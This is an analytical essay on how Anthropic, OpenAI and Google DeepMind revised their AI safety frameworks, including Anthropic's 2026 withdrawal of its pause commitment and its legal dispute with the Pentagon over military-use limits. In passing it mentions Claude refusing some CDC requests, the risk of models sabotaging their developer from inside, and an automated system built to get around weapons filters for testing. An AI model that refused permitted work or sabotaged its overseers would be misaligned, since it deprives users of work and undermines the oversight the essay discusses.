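The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. In 2024, Anthropic promised to deal with "most" insider risk, excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the promise to "basic" insider risk, excluding anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first deployment under ASL-3 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

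Anthropic argued that theft by insiders contributes little to the dangers ASL-3 addresses. The concern about weapons is that many people will get a model without working safeguards, and a jailbreak that anyone can use is more likely to cause this than a dishonest employee. The concern about automated AI research is mainly that the model will sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

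The argument about weapons is reasonable, but a thief might take a valuable model for commercial reasons and pass it on, and many people would then have an unguarded copy after all. The standard also still commits the company to protection against organised criminals, who often get in by taking over an employee's account.

The argument about AI research fits poorly with what Anthropic had written seven months earlier. It had said then that it expected its new research threshold to require protection even against theft by states, especially if a model could dramatically speed up progress. Anthropic cited no new finding to explain why theft now mattered so little at the lower end of that threshold.

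Anthropic called the revision "minor". Whether that is right depends on how many employees could request access, and Anthropic said only that the number capable of theft was relatively small. Its list of changes also did not say whether its security already met the old wording. If it did, the revision made little difference to Anthropic at the time. If it did not, the old policy would have required Anthropic to take temporary measures just as strong or, failing that, delete the weights.

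Some evidence counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was just avoiding a burden. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it. If Anthropic had been determined to avoid the burden, it could have argued that the model fell short of the threshold. It said in a later policy review that the standard had led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. Anthropic seems to have accepted most of the burden of ASL-3 and lightened one part of it at the last moment.

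### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risk categories in its original framework, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The fear was that a model might manipulate people on a large scale, for instance before an election. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and said it would instead handle the problem through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

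In the new version, OpenAI set five criteria for a tracked category. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions from society as a whole. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision, so they are not a finding about persuasion. It did not say which criteria persuasion failed, and it reported no test results.

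*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because models were getting more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, argued that persuasion might be especially dangerous for children and people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading a risk just as their models "seem to be inching up" on it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even put persuasion on its new list of risks for further research.

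An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Anthropic had already taken a similar position. In a footnote to its 2024 policy, it acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out because it considered the risk not yet well enough understood. According to Goldman and Kahn, a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI also made testing for disinformation risks voluntary around the time of OpenAI's decision, which dismayed some members of the European Parliament.

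This makes OpenAI's decision easier to defend as a judgement about which rules should cover the risk. Usage rules are a sensible way to counter a propaganda campaign, which needs many conversations and leaves traces. They are less effective when a model is too persuasive in general, because the company will discover this only after releasing it. The old framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that it rated above medium risk on persuasion, and OpenAI dropped that restriction without showing that the restriction had been wrong.

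OpenAI also downgraded autonomous replication to a research category, six months after Anthropic turned its own threshold for it into a checkpoint. OpenAI considered its account of the threat too immature for full tracking. The evidence may have led both companies to the same conclusion, or OpenAI may have seen less reason to keep the rule once Anthropic had relaxed it. OpenAI did say it had drawn on other companies' updated frameworks.

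### Google DeepMind's missing number

In its 2025 revision, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under the old definition, Zhu reports, a model reached the threshold by "substantially accelerating" progress beyond its 2020–2024 pace, with "2x" as an example. The new definition keeps the word "substantially" but compares progress only with "historical rates", so it has neither the numerical example nor the specific dates. The only explanation Zhu quotes for the change is the word "sharpened".

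One legitimate reason for removing the figure is that nobody knows how to measure the speed of AI research precisely, although Zhu does not report that the company gave this reason. Anthropic's equivalent threshold in 2024 was two years of average progress in one year. To calculate the average, Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind the best models grew about 35-fold a year, combining a factor of 4.2 from more computing, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after training. The last factor was an informal estimate. If it were really 2, the yearly figure would be about 24, and the two-year threshold, which is the square of the yearly figure, would fall by more than half.

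Still, outsiders learn more from a rough number than from "substantially". If researchers found that a model had tripled the pace, Google DeepMind could hardly have denied that its old example applied. Under the new wording, it could argue that tripling was not substantial compared with some earlier period. Google DeepMind could also have kept the number and explained it, as Anthropic did in 2026 when readers said its doubling threshold was ambiguous. Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers.

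### Four tests

Four questions help to judge whether a company revised a commitment because it understood the risk better or because the commitment had become inconvenient. Did the company publish its evidence? Was a model already close to the threshold? Did the same revision make anything else stricter? What would the company have given up by keeping the rule?

| Revision | Evidence published | Nearness of a model | Stricter elsewhere | Cost of keeping the rule |
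|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's replication checkpoint (October 2024) | None, only a changed judgement | Unclear, but all its models were at ASL-2 | Yes, a threshold for AI research | ASL-3 safeguards, still unfinished, if a model crossed it |
| Anthropic's six-month interval (October 2024) | Some, from its own testing | Not tied to one threshold | Yes, as above | Staff time, perhaps more missed deadlines |
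| Anthropic's insider exclusion (May 2025) | None, only an argument | Eight days before the first ASL-3 release | No | Unknown, possibly a delay to Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion (April 2025) | None, only new criteria | OpenAI gave no result | Yes, on misbehaviour by its own models | Testing, possibly a blocked release |
| Google DeepMind's "2x" (2025) | None | Unknown | Yes, in other clauses | Unknown |

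A better understanding of the risk is most convincing as an explanation for the longer testing interval, because Anthropic had tried the old schedule and could describe what went wrong. It is least convincing for the exclusion of insiders, mainly because of the timing of that change. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of telling adaptation from weakening may matter more when a company changes its rules close to a high-stakes release, and they cite Lovely on one such case.

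But the timing of a revision is weaker evidence than it looks. A company examines a security standard most closely when it is about to apply it, so it will find real mistakes then, though that is also when it has the most to gain from finding them.

Stricter rules elsewhere are a good sign only if they constrain what the company does. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme, which was prudent but did not affect any model it was selling. OpenAI's revision did more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, praised it for covering the danger that a model misbehaves inside the company, which the first version had hardly mentioned, but judged that it was not much of a commitment because it was too vague about how good the safeguards must be.

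The revisions as a whole also weakened more commitments than they strengthened. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's October 2024 version weakened 47 existing commitments and strengthened 10, and Google DeepMind's 2025 version weakened 17 and strengthened 7. Like the industry-wide count, this is only slight evidence against learning as the explanation.

### Why uncertain tests hide the reason

Tests seldom give clear answers, which makes it easier for a company to pass off a convenient change as a discovery. Suppose Tern has ten defensible tests of whether its model is dangerous, and five of them put the model below the threshold. An honest company that picked a test at random would clear the model half the time, while a company that picked a test in order to release the model would clear it every time. Tern's switch to a test that clears the model therefore only doubles the odds that it chose the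 test for convenience. If only one of the ten tests had cleared the model, the same switch would have multiplied those odds by ten.

Outsiders learn more from a company's whole history of such choices than from any single revision. Five independent choices that all favour Tern multiply the odds by 32, although the real figure is lower if the original tests were too strict.

This can happen without anyone at Tern being dishonest. Staff look hardest for faults in rules that delay their work, and since most early rules have faults, they will find some. They have less reason to check whether a rule that delays nobody is too lax. Every revision could therefore be right while the framework as a whole still shifted in the company's favour.

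Anthropic's approach to testing in 2024 allowed more of this kind of judgement. The company replaced predefined tests with a general duty to argue that a model was safely below each threshold, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. If it could not make the argument, it had to treat the model as dangerous. This rightly put the burden of proof on the company, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough.

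By 10 February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its best model could do an entry-level researcher's job, and said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In response, it took the extra step of publishing a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. Two weeks later, the same uncertainty led Anthropic to promise less in version 3.0 of its policy, where it wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

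A company can make an honest revision easier to recognise by holding its next model to the old rule and applying the new rule only to later models. If Anthropic had done this with Claude Opus 4, the change to its insider rule could not have helped it release that model, and outsiders would have had much less reason to be suspicious of the timing.

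## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026

From September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing new models whenever it could not make them safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such promise. Anthropic explained the change in the policy itself, in an announcement and in an interview with TIME. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, gave his own account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). These explanations overlap but differ on how much competition mattered.

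### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment that opened Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Williams and Freund list other cuts. Anthropic had set safety levels for two steps beyond its current models, but now specifies safeguards only one step ahead. It no longer promises to write an "affirmative case", an argument that it has controlled the risks, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks and deleted its references to hacking, without giving a reason. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer thinks these risks are likely to become catastrophic.

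Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against theft and misuse, and promised to maintain or improve them regardless of what its competitors do. An outside reviewer still checks about once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

Many of the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do alongside what it thinks every developer should do. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer have security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, and controls that would prevent even the chief executive from misusing the model. Anthropic itself promises to research stronger security, monitor all critical development work and regularly test the model's behaviour. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations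 on its own.

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. A missing safeguard could have forced the company to stop training under the old policy. Karnofsky expects staff to keep working towards the new goals to avoid embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews.

One goal was to build an automated system that could get around Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic chose the goal, judged the result and had been moderately confident of success from the start.

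The other addition is a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and Anthropic must explain in it whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The policy requires outside experts to review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions.

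### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's conduct depends on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
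| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Overall protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it reaches that level |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Appendix A contains no promise to delay in a close race if a rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears, or if Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. If Anthropic has three rivals and is 80% sure that each is careful, independently of the others, it is only about 51% sure that all three are, which is hardly strong evidence.

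The earlier policies also had escape clauses, which Williams and Freund show became broader over time. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards imminent global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

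Williams and Freund observe that version 3.0 reverses the policy's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the new policy lets it continue, where the old one required it to wait.

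Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first unless others have promised to hold back. This is slightly overstated, because the company would still delay a highly capable model if it had a significant lead. But Anthropic would decide whether a lead was significant, and a lead of a few weeks probably would not count.

Even Karnofsky expects little from Appendix A. He describes it as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks. He says a company can rarely know how well its competitors protect their models. He didn't want Anthropic to promise a costly pause that nobody would think was a good idea when the time came.

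### Later versions

Anthropic's list of versions shows that it revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May. The 8 July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still omits the pause commitment and repeats that the company cannot on its own follow its recommendations for the industry.

The changes to the thresholds matter because the thresholds help determine when Anthropic must delay. By version 3.4, a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company sees or expects AI progress at double its normal pace and automated research is a plausible cause. This is clearer than the February wording, but the second condition may be hard to recognise until the acceleration has begun, when a delay would set Anthropic back most.

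Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In February, the test was whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team build one. By July, the test was whether the model could replace scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. That seems like a higher bar, since a model could greatly help a team that still needed an expert.

### What Anthropic gave as its reasons

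In the policy, Anthropic attributes the withdrawal to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 contains the same wording.

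In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: its tests had produced ambiguous results, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strongest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. It gave the example of biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. It could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could have given better evidence, but they took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

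Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on rivals. He told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in an interview published on 24 February, according to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He said that if Anthropic stopped, it would probably lose its relevance as a company that understands the frontier of the technology, without making the world any safer. This argument assumes that Anthropic's progress does not push its rivals to go faster.

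Kaplan denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". His denial is reasonable for Anthropic's existing safeguards, which it did not lower, but harder to accept for future models, because the company had promised to stop unless it was ready and now promises to stop only in special circumstances.

Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, disagreed with some of this. He wrote that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and that neither a sudden rise in danger nor new disappointment with governments had prompted it. He thought the lack of political will had been clear for some time.

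The main flaw Karnofsky describes concerned the next level of safeguards, which many people took to require protection against theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. A report by RAND, a research organisation, describes the highest level of security against such attackers as "currently not possible".

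The second flaw followed from the first. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which could badly damage the company. Karnofsky says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure. He argues that the company can be more honest about its risks if acknowledging them does not force it to slow down or stop.

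### Which flaws were new discoveries?

Anthropic could fairly say that it learned how ambiguous its tests were after writing the policy. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large and expensive trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that a pause at the first sign of danger would have looked like raising a false alarm. In 2023, he and others had imagined that the same evidence would be enough both to stop a company and to persuade a government.

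But Karnofsky had long believed that a company could not protect its models from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, hoping that regulation would come or that the companies would "figure something out". The difficulty was therefore already known, but by 2026 the thresholds were closer and no law was coming that would solve it.

Ambiguous tests also explain only part of what Anthropic did. They are a good reason to replace fixed thresholds with broader judgements about risk, but a company could do that and still promise to stop if it judged the risk too high. Anthropic cites competition as its reason for dropping that promise. Karnofsky writes that a long pause might make sense if everyone else paused too, but he doesn't find that plausible.

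Karnofsky nevertheless rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. But a pause is also an opportunity for the rival in the game with Tern and Petrel, where each company does best by racing while the other pauses. For the comparison to fail, he would need to show that some rivals would prefer a race even to a pause that everyone was certain to observe. That may be true of companies that are behind and want to catch up, but he chose not to name any.

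### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day the US defence secretary told it to drop its limits on military use, but the history of the rewrite makes it very unlikely that the government forced the change.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, knew of a discussion in January 2025, widely accessible to staff, about something like version 3.0. Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. Many employees could see near-final drafts for at least three months before the release, and Karnofsky also collected private feedback on previews. At least one goal in the new Roadmap dates from 19 February, five days before the ultimatum.

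Mowshowitz says the board approved the changes only "very recently", without giving a date. But even if the ultimatum arrived first thing in the morning, Anthropic could hardly have designed a new policy, written the supporting documents and given TIME an interview by 3 pm. Almost all of the work came before the ultimatum, so the claim that the ultimatum caused the rewrite fails the simplest hoop test.

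The dispute with the Pentagon had begun before that day, so nobody outside the company can rule out that it affected when the board voted. But it does not explain what the board voted for, because the drafts already existed.

The demand also concerned how a customer could use Claude, not when Anthropic could train or release models. There is no public evidence that any official asked Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. If Anthropic had been giving in to coercion, it would probably have changed the rule that officials objected to, but it kept the core of that rule.

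The government may have affected the pause commitment by not passing a law that bound every developer. Such a law would have removed much of the risk of stopping alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. This fits the explanation that Anthropic withdrew the commitment because regulation had become less likely, which could be true even if nobody threatened the company.

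### Was the pause ever binding?

Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, but many people thought the company had bound itself to it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

The best-known written example dates from 2023, when a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause.

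After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy clearly showed where the limits were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That reading of the exchange is fair, and Thomas also thought critics had taken the comment out of context. But it doesn't address Habryka's broader complaint, which is based on many conversations. Hubinger also said that people should now have less confidence in the original plan for such policies, because it had depended on governments turning them into law.

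Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misleading impression. He points out that METR's first article on these policies suggested an escape clause, and says that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. Thomas goes further, saying that Anthropic's early text and many employees' statements made the promises sound much more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own.

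Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic had used the pause commitment to recruit people who cared about safety, dismiss critics and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were considering tougher laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about laws, saying the company had hoped that a successful voluntary policy would become the basis for binding ones. He added that if the policy turned out to be a bad idea, it was better to learn that before making it compulsory.

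Karnofsky's own account is good evidence that the pause commitment had some force. Staff would have felt little pressure to keep a model below a threshold if they had expected the company to cross it and rewrite the rule the next day. He also describes the revision as long and laborious, so he does not accept that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The commitment was revisable and conditional, but breaking it was hard enough to affect how people worked.

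### Could Anthropic have kept the promise?

Williams and Freund consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when required, at the risk of falling behind. It could have formally kept the promise but used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something in return. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought a pause was very likely.

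Their first reaction had been negative, and they still have reservations. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open. They also point out that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff working towards its safety goals. They argue that if the real problem is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

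Habryka is a severe critic of Anthropic, but he thinks it was right to drop the policy. In his view, the company should never have published something so unworkable, and people should hold it responsible for doing so. Mowshowitz agrees that an open reversal is better than a quiet change just before a release. But he doubts that Anthropic can still use the word "commitment", and would call its new promises intentions. In his second article on the policy, he says that its basic design principle is flexibility, so its exact wording matters less than usual.

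Karnofsky wishes people would judge changes like this one on their merits. That is reasonable for a rule about how often to run a test, but people can only plan around a promise to pause if they expect the company to keep it even when it would rather not. An employee who chose Anthropic because of the promise loses something they relied on, even if the new policy is better.

Anthropic could also have waited until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky conceded that this would not obviously have been wrong, but objected that staff would have had two conflicting plans, one with achievable goals and one with goals they expected to abandon. He also thought that scrapping the promise at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies, and that the last moment might come relatively soon.

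### Competition as an expected cost

The explanation that best fits the removal of the pause is that Anthropic expected competition to make pausing too expensive. This had not yet happened. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost, and it changed the policy before it had to meet the levels it considered out of reach. Its statement that the feared situation "has not yet arisen" is therefore consistent with this explanation, but it means Anthropic gave up a promise because of a forecast.

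Karnofsky complains that the old policy distorted planning and risk assessment every day. It did so because staff expected that a future pause would be both required and damaging. Another requirement was closer to taking effect. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, and two weeks before the change it had found it hard to rule out that a model could. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement.

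Design flaws also help explain the changes, especially the move away from fixed thresholds. They are less convincing as a separate explanation for ending the pause commitment, because a company without rivals could have taken years to build better security, though it would still have lost revenue while it waited. Fading hopes of regulation made the forecast worse by leaving Anthropic little reason to think that everyone would have to stop together. There is no evidence that an investor asked for the change.

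In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), a step its February explanation had made sound unlikely. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that the company wanted better security and alignment before training and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

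Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that even a company with impatient shareholders may be able to pause briefly. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long pause, and Amodei had published his plans for AI regulation at the same time, which may also have affected the price.

Conditions had also changed since February. OpenAI had already slowed its work on Astra, and the leading laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, so Anthropic had less reason to fear stopping alone. Nolan notes that it was also under heavy criticism from safety researchers, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Any of these could have influenced the decision.

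Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may or may not qualify, and it is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought it might take to build security that could withstand state attackers. Anthropic also chose this pause itself and announced it after it had begun, so a rival deciding whether to slow down could not have counted on it in advance, as it might have counted on a promise it believed.

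## The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its last two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, the government imposed penalties, and Anthropic sued. The lawsuits made emails and internal memos public, so outsiders can see much more of this dispute than of most decisions about AI safety. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the facts that neither side disputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August.

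### Bargaining over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the defence department had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic let military users do more with Claude than its ordinary customers could. By January 2026 the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and fires without a person's decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

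At first the department did not treat the limits as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that the people who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data, and that Claude was not reliable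 enough to make lethal decisions alone. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry in a memorandum ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

All of this was bargaining. The place on GenAI.mil was an inducement. The memorandum went further by putting future contracts of every kind at risk, but Anthropic was not entitled to them.

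Anthropic made its largest known concession at this stage. The record contains no mention of a penalty before 24 February, so the company seems to have given up most of its restrictions to get a deal. Lin does not list those restrictions. The concession may never have taken effect, because the talks broke down before the two sides signed a new contract.

### The ultimatum

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure.

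Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

Before that meeting, Anthropic had risked losing only the department as a customer. Now the department was also threatening Anthropic's business with customers who had no objection to its terms. Anthropic made no concessions, and on 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree to the department's demand, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

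The two threats contradict each other. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to fill orders the government needs for national defence. Using it would have meant treating Claude as essential to the military, whereas a supply chain designation means treating a product as too dangerous for the military to use. Lin took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage by Anthropic.

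The two threats make sense together as ways of getting Anthropic to sign, because each gave the company more to lose by refusing. A defender of the department could argue that they were also consistent in substance, because Claude was a risk with the restrictions and an asset without them. But the department's written case was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, and an official who believed that would hardly want to force the company to keep supplying them.

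### The penalties and the laws behind them

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as defence six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The department completed the paperwork on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day.

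The department used two different statutes, and some of the penalties had no statute behind them at all.

| Penalty | Legal basis | What the law allows | Result in court by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | He cited none | Not applicable | Lin found it retaliatory and granted an injunction against agencies carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Not applicable | Lin ruled it unlawful |
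| Designation under section 3252 | A law on sensitive military systems | Excluding a supplier from those systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluding a supplier from an agency's contracts and related subcontracts if "any person" might sabotage or manipulate its technology | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

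Congress passed section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into military networks, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. Before using the power, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. An article on Just Security, another legal site, described section 3252 as a narrow power for protecting the most sensitive systems and warned against using it to settle a contract dispute.

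Section 4713 has similar requirements, which Judge Gregory Katsas set out in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The agency must normally warn the supplier and let it respond before acting, but it may delay both steps if national security is urgently at stake. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review the decision, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in that court and one in California.

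Hegseth's announcement went further than either statute allows. Neither law would let the department object if a company sold boots to the army and used Claude only to answer its civilian customers, but under the announcement that company would have to choose between the army and Anthropic.

The talks continued after the penalties. On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic in a memorandum as an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, he thanked Amodei for a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here". At least one side must have been making concessions, but the public record doesn't show which side or what it conceded, and Anthropic did not drop either limit.

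### The department's argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Though insulting, the accusation rests on a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president whose use of force they dislike, but not the head of an AI company. If Congress and the courts permit a military operation, it is hard to see why a supplier should decide whether it goes ahead.

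The department also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on 4 December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander under fire could hardly rely on it. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the department imposed any penalty, Amodei assured it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

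Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped it fix the problem. Even so, a buyer could reasonably wonder what else Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. Another Lawfare article describes the government's concern that Anthropic had built undisclosed limits into its products.

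Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

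This is a good argument for the department to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. It is a much weaker argument for the wider penalties. Anthropic gains no influence over military operations when a housing agency or a boot maker uses Claude. Congress is also elected, and it had decided when a defence secretary may exclude a supplier.

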